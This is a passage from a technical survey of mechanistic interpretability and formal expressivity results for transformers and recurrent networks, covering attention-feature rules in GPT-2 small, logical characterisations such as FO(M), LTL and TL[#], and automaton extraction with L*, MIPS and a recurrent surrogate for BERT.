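One first-layer feature fires at the end of web addresses, on the pattern "[://] … [com]", unless the address contains "twitter". The value scores for "://" and "twitter" are 0.119 and −0.007, and their attention scores are 0.079 and 0.097, respectively. For equal activations and attention, the negative contribution from "twitter" is 17 times smaller than the positive contribution from "://", so "twitter" probably suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". A search that requires a negative value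 score would miss a token that had the same effect on attention but a value score of exactly zero.

On ordinary text, passages with the distractor had lower average activations than passages with only the pair. To test whether the distractor was responsible, Friedman and colleagues took passages that activated a first-layer feature and put the word that most strongly triggers the distractor in front of them. The average activation fell as they added more copies but stayed well above zero, so the rule "active unless the distractor is present" would often be wrong if read literally. Any added word also takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would be needed to show how much of the drop the distractor caused.

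### What the rules leave out

The test reduced every activation to on or off, which discards the feature's strength. Later layers receive that strength, and much of the effect of distractors is to lower it.

The rules also treat each pair separately, although the attention score sums over all pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applies a similar decomposition to single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two separate matches direct attention to "Sue", one between features for "Mary" and "token after Mary", and one between two features for the name of an aunt or uncle. A bias term adds a general tendency to attend to names. A list joined by "or" would include both matches but would not show that they reinforce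 each other.

A pair can also be outweighed by another pair at the same position. Friedman and colleagues suggest that "If" and "then" might attract each other while features for their positions cancel the attraction over long distances. Requiring a positive attention score doesn't establish whether a pair matters, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

In some heads, some features determine where the head attends and others determine what it copies. For example, a feature that fires after an adjective might use position to find the previous token and meaning to recognise the adjective. The extraction method looks for features that do both jobs, so it would handle this case badly.

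In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens, so the rules are readable. In later layers, a rule's conditions are themselves features that need rules, which leads to longer patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c] → d". MLP layers also help compute those features, so a description that ignores them is incomplete.

These results depend on the chosen autoencoder. Friedman and colleagues adapted their training setup from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which reports that 97 percent of sampled features in the first layer of GPT-2 small were judged interpretable, compared with 63 percent in the last. The worse fit in later layers may therefore be partly due to the features rather than the form of the rules.

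Two papers from 2026 explain attention without a fixed dictionary. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* splits attention scores along directions obtained from the head's own weight matrices. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the number of directions that mattered generally fell during training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds small groups of directions for particular features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained.

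### Relations, ranges and replacement tests

Even an accurate list of pairs can miss what the pairs have in common. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as all belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of cases, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Skip-gram rules would need a separate entry for each combination of country and city. A first-order rule could be "attend to a city that is not in this country", but it needs a relation between the city and the country, and autoencoder features describe one position at a time. The rule would also cover only part of the head's behaviour, since many of the head's top examples didn't fit the pattern.

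Another head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Feature pairs from individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Competition between positions remains hard to extract. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A the higher score. They studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they couldn't tell how often heads do this. Kamath and colleagues could see negative contributions but had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

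In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead describe the whole attention pattern, which includes the outcome of this competition. They had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. To score each program, they compared the predicted and real weights at each position, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. For GPT-2 small, the best programs averaged 69 percent according to the main text and 61 percent according to the appendix, so roughly 76 to 82 percent of the attention was on the right tokens. These programs describe which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them.

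Hayes and colleagues then replaced the model's real attention patterns with the programs' output. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16 percent in the best case. In GPT-2 small, using the programs harmed text prediction less than deleting the same heads. On question-answering benchmarks, however, replacement and deletion gave almost the same scores until about half of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many of the best-fitting programs attend only to the first token, and the heads they describe may contribute so little that a good description and a missing head give similar scores on these benchmarks.

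## Whole transformers translated into logic

The pattern rules for GPT-2 small describe one attention feature at a time, and only approximately. Theorists have proved that an entire idealised transformer, with all its heads and MLPs, has an exact equivalent in logic. The type of logic depends on how precisely the idealised transformer stores numbers, which positions it can attend to, and whether it receives each token's position. These assumptions determine whether the logic has formulas for majority and parity.

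### Formulas about positions

In first-order logic over strings, variables stand for positions, a(x) means that the letter at position *x* is an *a*, and ∃x means "there is a position *x*". *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives this formula for "a *c* preceded by a *b* preceded by an *a*":

∃x (c(x) and ∃y < x (b(y) and ∃x < y a(x)))

The three letters don't have to be adjacent. The formula uses the variable *x* first for the position of the *c* and then for the position of the *a*, because the condition on the *a* doesn't depend on where the *c* is.

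Linear temporal logic, or LTL, has no variables. Each formula is true or false at a given position, and its operators refer to earlier positions. P φ ("previously") is true if φ holds at some earlier position, and Y φ ("yesterday") is true if φ holds at the position just before. The formula above becomes P(c and P(b and P a)). Here we evaluate the whole formula at an end marker just after the last letter.

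| Strings that … | Formula |
|---|---|
| begin with *a* | P(a and not P true) |
| end with *a* | Y a |
| contain *a* immediately followed by *b* | P(b and Y a) |

The first formula finds an *a* with nothing before it. Full LTL also has the operator "φ since ψ", which is true if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. With this operator, LTL defines exactly the same sets of strings as first-order logic with an order on positions. These sets are called the star-free languages, because they have regular expressions that use "or", "followed by" and "not" but never the star, which means "repeat any number of times". For example, the strings *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on can be described without a star as the nonempty strings that don't begin with *b*, don't end with *a*, and never have the same letter twice in a row.

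### Theorems and their assumptions

A head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/*n*. If the network stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, this weight rounds to zero when *n* is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, avoid this problem by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They prove that every such transformer has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, or FO(M). The quantifier M means "for at least half of all positions". For example, a string consists of some *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s if at least half its letters are *a*'s, at least half are *b*'s, and no *a* comes after a *b*.

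This theorem shows that every log-precision transformer has an equivalent FO(M) sentence, but it doesn't show the converse. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent log-precision transformer.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, found that transformers with a simpler kind of attention can recognise all the star-free languages and no others. In their model, each head attends to a single position, no position can attend to itself, and there are no position encodings.

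Real transformers use softmax, which averages over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, kept softmax but rounded every number to a fixed precision. They proved that these transformers have the same expressive power as LTL with "previously" as its only temporal operator, written LTL[P]. Such a transformer can check how a string begins but not how it ends.

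Attending to one position can be more powerful than averaging over many, depending on how a head breaks ties. According to *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026), hard attention that picks the latest of several tied positions matches full LTL, while hard attention that picks the earliest matches only LTL[P], as softmax attention does. Picking the latest match lets the network find what happened most recently, which "since" requires.

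Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, rounded everything except the sums inside attention. Their transformers match a temporal logic called TL[#], whose formulas can count. The term #[φ] is the number of positions so far at which φ holds, and formulas can add and compare such terms. A string of brackets is balanced if it satisfies

#[(] = #[)] and #[ #[(] < #[)] ] = 0

The second half requires that no prefix of the string has more closing brackets than opening ones. TL[#] is equivalent to C-RASP, a programming language in the RASP family that can count. Both translations preserve depth, so a transformer with *k* layers corresponds to a formula with counts nested *k* deep.

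Some heads in current models attend only to a window of recent tokens, usually to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that at fixed precision these heads add the operator "at one of the last *k* positions" to the logic. A window of one token gives Y, the strongest version. A head with a window of two can detect a recent *a* but can't always determine whether it was one or two positions back.

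The table lists all these results, with a verdict on the two test tasks for strings of every length:

| Transformer | Logic | Type of result | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision grows with log of length | FO(M) | upper bound | yes | yes |
| Hard attention, strict masking, no position encodings | full LTL | exact | no | no |
| Softmax, fixed precision throughout, no position encodings | LTL[P] | exact | no | no |
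| Same, but sums inside attention unrounded | TL[#] | exact | yes | no |
| Fixed precision, windows of *k* tokens only | LTL with "one of the last *k*" | exact | no | no |
| Fixed precision, windowed and unrestricted heads | LTL with P and "one of the last *k*" | exact | no | no |

The same logic can be an upper or a lower bound on what transformers can express, depending on their numerical precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists an earlier theorem that a logic with counting and remainders can express everything fixed-precision transformers can, and that transformers computing with exact real numbers can express everything in that logic.

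### From an attention head to a count

A small example shows how attention becomes a statement about counts. Suppose a head reads strings of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s. Each *a* has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 1, each *b* has 2 and −1, and each *c* has 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted average

(#[a] − 2 #[b]) / (#[a] + 2 #[b] + #[c])

Suppose the network rounds this output down to a multiple of ¼. We can then translate it as follows:

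1. The rounded output is at least ¼ exactly when the fraction is at least ¼. Multiplying out gives 4 #[a] − 8 #[b] ≥ #[a] + 2 #[b] + #[c], or 3 #[a] ≥ 10 #[b] + #[c].
2. In the same way, the rounded output is at least ½ exactly when #[a] ≥ 6 #[b] + #[c].
3. The rounded output is therefore exactly ¼ when the first inequality holds and the second doesn't. For *aaaab*, the first reads 12 ≥ 10 and the second 4 ≥ 6, so the output is ¼. (Before rounding, it is ⅓.)
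4. If the scores also depend on the vector at the current position, we write separate inequalities for each vector that can occur there.
5. The MLP works on one position at a time and has finitely many possible inputs, so a propositional formula can describe it.
6. The next layer's heads count the positions at which these formulas hold, which adds one level of nesting.

The inequalities have the same form as the one for attention features in GPT-2 small, but this translation covers every layer and the final answer.

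When precision grows, the vectors no longer come from one fixed finite list, so we can't write an inequality for each. Merrill and Sabharwal instead first translate the transformer into circuits with threshold gates, which test whether enough of their inputs are 1. FO(M) can express these tests because majority quantifiers can also define "exactly *k* positions" and "at least *k* positions".

If the network also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a fixed limit, because only a bounded number of positions can have a weight above zero. LTL[P] can express this bounded counting. For example, "at least two earlier *a*'s" is P(a and P a). *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* points out that every threshold has its own finite formula, but that this doesn't make unlimited counting possible.

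Proving an exact match also requires translating formulas into transformers. Li and Cotterell give each part of the formula its own dimension of the residual stream, which is 1 at positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. To compute P φ, a head attends evenly to all earlier positions where φ is true. If there are too many such positions, their attention weights round to zero and the head detects none of them.

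They fix this with a second layer. Suppose a head can cover only one position, and φ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first head finds position 1 when it looks back from positions 2 and 3, but fails from position 4 on. The network marks every position where φ is true and the first head succeeds, which is only position 3. A head in the second layer looks for marked positions, so it finds position 3 from positions 4 and 5. Combining the two heads with "or" gives the right answer everywhere.

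### What changes the verdict on majority and parity

In TL[#], majority is written #[b] < #[a]. In FO(M), it is written "not M x b(x)", which means that fewer than half the letters are *b*'s. The temporal logics without counting can't express majority, because a DFA can recognize every set of strings they define, and no DFA can keep an unlimited count.

The conclusion about majority therefore depends on whether very small attention weights round to zero. In practice, they may not. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a common 16-bit number format allows attention to be spread evenly over up to 2²⁶ tokens (about 67 million), while an 8-bit format allows only about 2,048.

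Parity requires both counting the *a*'s and checking whether the count is even. In FO(M), this means that either the string has no *a*'s, or exactly *k* letters are *a*'s for some position *k* whose last binary digit is 0. A transformer could do the same. One head would compute the share of *a*'s, and a later head would use it to find position *k*, whose encoding would show whether *k* is even. This requires both position encodings and precision that grows with the length of the string.

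The strings of only *a*'s that ruled out parity for a single attention feature also rule it out for all of TL[#]. Suppose that, from some position on, a formula φ is always true or always false. Then #[φ] eventually either goes up by one at each step or stays the same, so a comparison between sums of such counts also eventually stays true or stays false. The formulas for single letters are constant on these strings, and building up from them shows that every formula in TL[#] eventually settles on one value, whereas parity changes with each added *a*.

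Encodings that give only the remainder of a position, such as whether it is odd or even, don't help TL[#]. If we put *d* − 1 *b*'s after each *a*, where *d* is a common multiple of all the divisors, the positions of all the *a*'s have the same remainders, so the argument works block by block.

Transformers that use fixed precision throughout can't compute majority or parity, whatever their position encoding. Kolaitis and Sengupta list theorems that place these transformers inside AC⁰, which contains neither task. Strict masking, which stops a position from attending to itself, makes hard and softmax attention more expressive, but the table shows that it isn't enough for either task.

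Intermediate text affects what a transformer can compute more than any of these assumptions. A model that can write down "even" or "odd" after each letter needs only one easy update per step. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers a single pass through the network, and their proof fails if the network's outputs are fed back in as input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with log precision, a polynomial amount of intermediate text, and heads that average over the highest-scoring positions can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

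Some limits on a single pass depend on unproven separations between complexity classes. FO(M) has the same power as TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with majority gates added. Tracking the order of five objects through any number of rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no log-precision transformer can do this in a single pass for inputs of every length. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open whether TC⁰ equals even the larger class PTIME, so nobody had yet separated TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, an AI system proved VP ≠ VNP, a separation between classes of algebraic circuits. But the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

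### Reading the formulas

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that FO(M), or an easier-to-use version of it, could be a good target language for programs extracted from transformers. Every part of an FO(M) sentence is a condition on the input, whereas a transformer's modules map one set of uninterpreted vectors to another. They describe the benefit for interpretability as speculative and leave it for later work.

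A layer-by-layer translation like the one above would be faithful in all three senses, as are the Boolean circuits compiled from 0-or-1 neurons. But its formulas follow the network's internal values too closely to be readable. If each of the 768 numbers at a position in GPT-2 small's residual stream has 16 bits, the translation needs 12,288 formulas after every block just to specify which bits are 1. A typical condition would be "the third bit of dimension 412 is 1 at this position", which is formally a statement about the input, but a reader learns nothing useful from it.

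Even the first layer is hard to read. The inequality 3 #[a] ≥ 10 #[b] + #[c] is simple because there are only three letters. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a corresponding inequality could have 50,000 counts, each with its own weight. In later layers, the counts refer to the previous layer's formulas instead of tokens. Theorists who build a transformer from a formula give every dimension a meaning, but the dimensions of a trained transformer may not have one.

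One of Merrill and Sabharwal's corollaries shows that an exact description may explain little. For any transformer covered by their theorem and any input, first-order formulas define three whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *i*, such that the transformer's answer is the *i*th binary digit of *a* divided by *b*, rounded down. A network that judges sentiment and one that checks grammar both fit this description, and their descriptions differ only in the formulas for the three numbers.

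Researchers also can't tell from a theorem about a class of transformers which of several equivalent formulas a particular transformer uses. They still have to examine the trained network.

Li and Cotterell did so on a small scale. They trained transformers to predict which symbols could come next in strings from three languages, then trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors to identify the state of a DFA for the same language. For the two languages that LTL[P] can define, the states were cleanly separated. For the third, they were mixed, and even a nonlinear classifier couldn't identify them perfectly, although the transformer's predictions were up to 98.3 percent accurate. A classifier can show that the vectors contain information about the state, but not that the transformer uses it.

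### Predicting what training finds

The theorists have a stronger case on length generalisation, which means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. If a language has a formula that works for every length, a transformer might learn the language from short examples. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang argue that constructions whose parameters don't depend on the input length are better predictors of length generalisation than constructions that need a new network for each length.

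Li and Cotterell trained transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They made 15 runs for each of twelve languages. For all five languages with an LTL[P] formula, at least one run was perfect. For the other seven, none was. Four of the results, in percent:

| Language | LTL[P] formula? | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|
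| Begins with a given letter | yes | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Ends with a given letter | no | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Balanced brackets, at most two deep | no | 83.4 | 64.2 |
| Parity | no | 52.1 | 50.6 |

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had at least one perfect run on all twelve languages, so the training data were sufficient.

The theorem that no transformer can compute parity applies to strings of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain why these transformers failed on the test strings. Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers, and they point out that attention could cover every position in their test strings without rounding to zero. A transformer that computes parity up to length 500 therefore exists. Its heads can compute the share of *a*'s and the length, and a large enough MLP can store the answer for every combination. Training didn't find this solution, and the training strings, which had at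 most 40 symbols, did little to favor it.

The brackets are an even clearer case. With a small addition, the earlier TL[#] formula defines balanced brackets nested at most two deep, so under TL[#]'s rounding assumptions a single transformer can handle every length. All 15 runs still made mistakes. This result fits LTL[P] better than TL[#], although LTL[P] assumes coarser rounding than the experiment used. But Merrill and Sabharwal cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned to recognise equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in that order, even in long strings. No formula in LTL[P] can define that pattern, so neither logic reliably predicts everything that training can find.

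TL[#] also makes predictions about depth. To check for "*a* … *b* … *c*", a formula can count the *c*'s that have a *b* before them that has an *a* before it, which takes three nested counts. Yang and colleagues proved that some problems need each additional level of nesting, so deeper transformers of this kind can solve problems that shallower ones can't. They tested this on strings made of alternating blocks, such as *aaabba*, which has three. According to the theory, *k* layers are enough for *k* + 2 blocks but not for *k* + 3:

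| Layers | Accuracy on *k* + 2 blocks | Accuracy on *k* + 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 100% | 49% |

The match is less exact for deeper networks. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but ten-layer transformers reached only 62 percent, so training again missed a solution that exists. The experiment also doesn't test the counting part of the logic, because LTL[P] can define all these languages too.

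The logic of local attention led to the prediction that combining unrestricted heads with heads that attend only to the previous token should help, because the local heads add the operator Y. In Li and Cotterell's experiments on eight formal languages, the combined models without position encodings were perfect up to length 500 on all six languages that have a formula with P and Y, and on neither of the other two. Position encodings could in theory remove some of the differences between window sizes, but neither of the two common encodings they tested could replace the local heads, and the encodings often made results worse.

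Li and Cotterell then trained models the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Replacing half the heads with heads that see only the previous token lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the position encoding. They describe this as a sanity check and warn that larger models may behave differently. The improvement may also have little to do with the logic, since the previous word is a strong clue to the next one and a small dataset gives unrestricted heads few examples to learn this from.

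## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks and transformers

Like Horn theories, DFAs can be learned exactly from membership and equivalence queries. Dana Angluin published the algorithm for this, L*, in 1987, five years before the Horn algorithm. A DFA also covers strings of every length, which no propositional formula does. Automata suit recurrent networks especially well because both read a string one symbol at a time. Transformers don't, so an automaton that gives all the right answers may still be a poor description of how a transformer computes them.

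### Learning an automaton from queries

An automaton's state is everything it remembers about the letters so far. Two beginnings of a string can therefore share a state if every ending leads to the same answer after both. L* looks for beginnings that some ending separates. It keeps a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending tried so far, and fills in each entry with a membership query. For parity, the empty ending is enough:

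| Beginning | Even number of *a*'s? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | yes |
| *a* | no |
| *b* | yes |
| *aa* | yes |
| *ab* | no |

The empty string gives the first state. The row for *b* matches the empty string's row, so *b* leads back to the first state. The row for *a* is different, so *a* leads to a second state. From the second state, *a* leads back to the first because the row for *aa* matches the empty string's row, and *b* stays in the second because the row for *ab* matches the row for *a*. Every transition now leads to a known state, so L* builds an automaton with the states "even so far" and "odd so far", and the equivalence query finds no counterexample. This takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

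L* uses counterexamples to find new endings. Suppose the target accepts strings whose number of *a*'s is divisible by three. With only the empty ending, *a* and *aa* look alike because the target rejects both, so L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without *a*'s. The counterexample *aaa* shows that *a* and *aa* differ when another *a* follows, so L* adds the ending *a* to its table and gives *aa* its own state. Every counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most *n* equivalence queries to learn a target with *n* states.

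For majority, the process never stops. After *aaa*, the ending *bb* leaves a majority of *a*'s, but after *aa* it doesn't. Longer runs of *b*'s separate longer runs of *a*'s in the same way, so every possible lead needs its own state. An automaton can still compute majority up to a fixed length. For strings of up to 50 letters, it needs only 51 states to count the lead of the *a*'s from −25 to 25, if the count stays at −25 or 25 when the next letter would take it out of that range.

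### Equivalence queries for a recurrent network

A recurrent network computes a new state vector from the previous one and the next letter, and uses the last vector to classify the string. Since computers store numbers with finitely many bits, such a network is technically a finite automaton. But a vector of fifty 32-bit numbers can take 2¹⁶⁰⁰ values, so the useful question is whether a small automaton behaves the same way.

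Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* to look for one. They replaced the equivalence query with a comparison between two machines. One is the automaton that L* proposes. The other comes from dividing the space of state vectors into regions and treating each region as a state, starting with a single region. The method explores both machines together, extending strings letter by letter and recording which automaton state goes with which region. It checks for two kinds of conflict:

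- The network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently. The string is then a counterexample for L*.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different automaton states. L* always proposes the smallest automaton for its language, so some ending separates the two states. The method attaches that ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains vectors that the network treats differently, and the method splits it.

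With parity, for example, the empty string and *a* are initially both in the single region, but the proposed automaton puts them in different states. The network, like the automaton, accepts one and rejects the other, so the method splits the region and does not change the automaton.

With so few regions, the search can end after checking only a few very short strings and accept an automaton that is far too small. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected string to check against every proposal, and make the first split much finer than later ones. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. But the two machines may agree with each other and still differ from the network, so passing the check doesn't prove that the automaton is equivalent to the network.

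The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata and recovered the exact target language from 36 of them within 30 seconds. On networks of this kind, an older method that splits every dimension of the state space in half often produced more than 60,000 states and hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

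Balanced brackets were harder because no DFA recognises them at every depth. Each counterexample led L* to add one more level of nesting to the automaton. Within 400 seconds, the automata were correct to depth eight, compared with two or three when random strings were used in place of the region method. Majority would presumably behave similarly, with each counterexample increasing the largest difference in symbol counts that the automaton can track.

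The search also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network classified simple email addresses with 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The network's real behaviour was so irregular that after three minutes L* had built an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings.

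### States that exist only in the partition

Dividing a continuous space into regions can create states that the network doesn't have. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) warned that extraction methods can return illusory automata because of discrete measurement and sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences between state vectors grow over time.

A toy case shows both problems. Suppose a network's state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.2 becomes 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.6. If we record only whether the number is below one half, we get two states, "low" and "high". But 0.2 and 0.3 are both low, and the next step takes 0.2 to 0.4, which is low, and 0.3 to 0.6, which is high. A method that samples one transition per region will record a single successor for "low" even though there isn't one. Smaller regions only delay the problem,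 because even very close states can move far apart. After twelve steps, 0.2 is back at 0.2, while 0.2001 has become about 0.61.

The method of Weiss and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because it splits a region only when two actual strings require it, and every state of the final automaton comes from the network's outputs. However, each state is still only a class of strings, and it isn't guaranteed to correspond to a region of the network's state space.

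Some trained networks behave like finite automata. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports networks that learned from short strings and often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. But Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learned languages no DFA can process.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested Kolen's worry on small transformers. The training sequences came from a process that moves at random among four hidden states and emits a symbol in each. X sorted the trained network's internal vectors into four clusters, counted how often one cluster followed another, and compared the result with the true transition probabilities. In the table, lower numbers mean a closer match, and "shuffled" means that the cluster labels were in random order:

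| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest setting, clustering recovered almost the same transitions from a network with random weights, so a good transition table is not evidence that the network learned those states. X used a more informative test, replacing a vector with one from another sequence and measuring how much the output changed. In the easiest setting, vectors from a different cluster changed the output by an average of 0.227 more than vectors from the same cluster. This difference fell to 0.072 in the middle setting and 0.002 in the hardest.

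### From state vectors to Python

Some recurrent networks arrange their state vectors so regularly that we can read off what the states mean. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a method called MIPS on this observation. It has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite the network in simpler coordinates that leave its behaviour unchanged, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
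3. Collect the state vectors and look for a grid, which suggests whole numbers, or for two, four, eight or more tight clusters, which suggest bits.
4. Write the network's updates as a lookup table, search for a short formula that reproduces the table, and insert it into a Python loop.

In one dimension, finding the grid is simple. The gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 0.2 plus 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 and 5, respectively).

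In a network trained to add binary numbers, the vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. The resulting program uses one bit for the output and the other for the carry, as in addition by hand. The choice of coordinates greatly affected readability. For the sum of the last five numbers, one program shifts each number along by one place and adds them up, but without the simplification in step 2, MIPS produced a program full of lines such as "−b + c + 190".

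MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had to guess each rule from a short example, while MIPS had a network that had already learned the task. The comparison also dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models.

MIPS solved parity but failed on majority, because the networks that learned majority used continuous variables and MIPS can only describe discrete ones. A small whole-number counter would have been enough for majority, since the lists had only 10 or 20 elements.

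These programs are closer to mechanistic faithfulness than an automaton from L*, because their whole-number variables correspond linearly to the network's state vector. But Michaud and colleagues scored the programs only on their outputs. They also used a proof checker to show that the addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, which could still fail on long inputs.

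### A recurrent stand-in for BERT

A BERT-type transformer processes all positions at once and classifies the string from the final vector of a special token at the start, so it has no state vector that it updates letter by letter. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network as a surrogate. For each string, the surrogate's last state vector had to match the transformer's classification vector, and its answer had to match the transformer's. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the surrogate.

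They tested 16 languages, with about as many accepted as rejected strings in each dataset. On eight of them, including binary numbers divisible by 2 or 4, all the agreement rates were 100 percent. The table gives six of the others:

| Language | Transformer and true answer | Surrogate and transformer | Automaton and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 (no odd run of 1s before an odd run of 0s) | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
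| Tomita 5 (even numbers of 0s and of 1s) | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 (0s minus 1s divisible by 3) | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Mod 3 (binary numbers divisible by 3) | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Mod 5 (binary numbers divisible by 5) | 51.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The parity row is strange. The transformer did no better than chance, and the surrogate agreed with it on only half the strings. Yet the automaton, which L* extracted by querying the surrogate and not the transformer, agreed with the transformer almost perfectly. If all the figures refer to the same strings, the automaton must disagree with the surrogate on at least 49.7 percent of them, so it describes the transformer far better than the network it was extracted from.

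One possible explanation is that the transformer gave nearly the same answer to every string. On balanced data, it would then be right about half the time, and a single-state automaton could match it almost perfectly. This conjecture doesn't explain the surrogate's score, since a constant answer should be easy to imitate. Perhaps the surrogate was mistakenly scored against the true answers instead of the transformer's. The share of strings the transformer accepted and the size of the parity automaton would help settle the question.

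The same issue affects the other languages that the transformer failed to learn. Zhang, Wei and Sun treat 50 percent agreement as chance, but the chance level depends on how often the transformer accepts. If it accepts three quarters of all strings regardless of their content, it is right about half the time on balanced data, and an automaton that accepts everything agrees with it 75 percent of the time. The rates of 69 to 76 percent on Mod 3, Mod 5, Tomita 5 and Tomita 6 may therefore be very weak evidence that the extracted automata match the transformer.

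For languages that the transformer hadn't fully learned, the automata had around 30 states, although each language needs fewer than ten. Zhang, Wei and Sun take this as a sign that the transformer memorised long patterns. But the automaton for Mod 3 differs from the transformer on 31 percent of strings, so its size is weak evidence about the transformer. Weiss and colleagues also found that L* produces large automata whenever the network it queries has failed to generalise. Here L* queried the surrogate, so the extra states may come from the surrogate's failure to generalise.

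Even a perfect score would not show that the transformer passes through the automaton's states. Zhang, Wei and Sun acknowledge this and call the state transitions a "simulation".

### Fewer steps than the automaton

A DFA takes 100 sequential steps to read 100 letters. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of letters in its input. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed how a transformer can still compute the same answer.

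Each letter can be treated as an instruction that changes the state. In parity, *a* means "switch" and *b* means "keep". Neighbouring instructions combine into one, and all the pairs can combine at the same time. For *abaabbab*:

| Round | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Start | switch, keep, switch, switch, keep, keep, switch, keep |
| 1 | switch, keep, keep, switch |
| 2 | switch, switch |
| 3 | keep |

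The result is "keep", so the number of *a*'s is even. Three rounds replace eight steps, and seven rounds are enough for 100 letters. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every DFA in this way, and that the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the input length.

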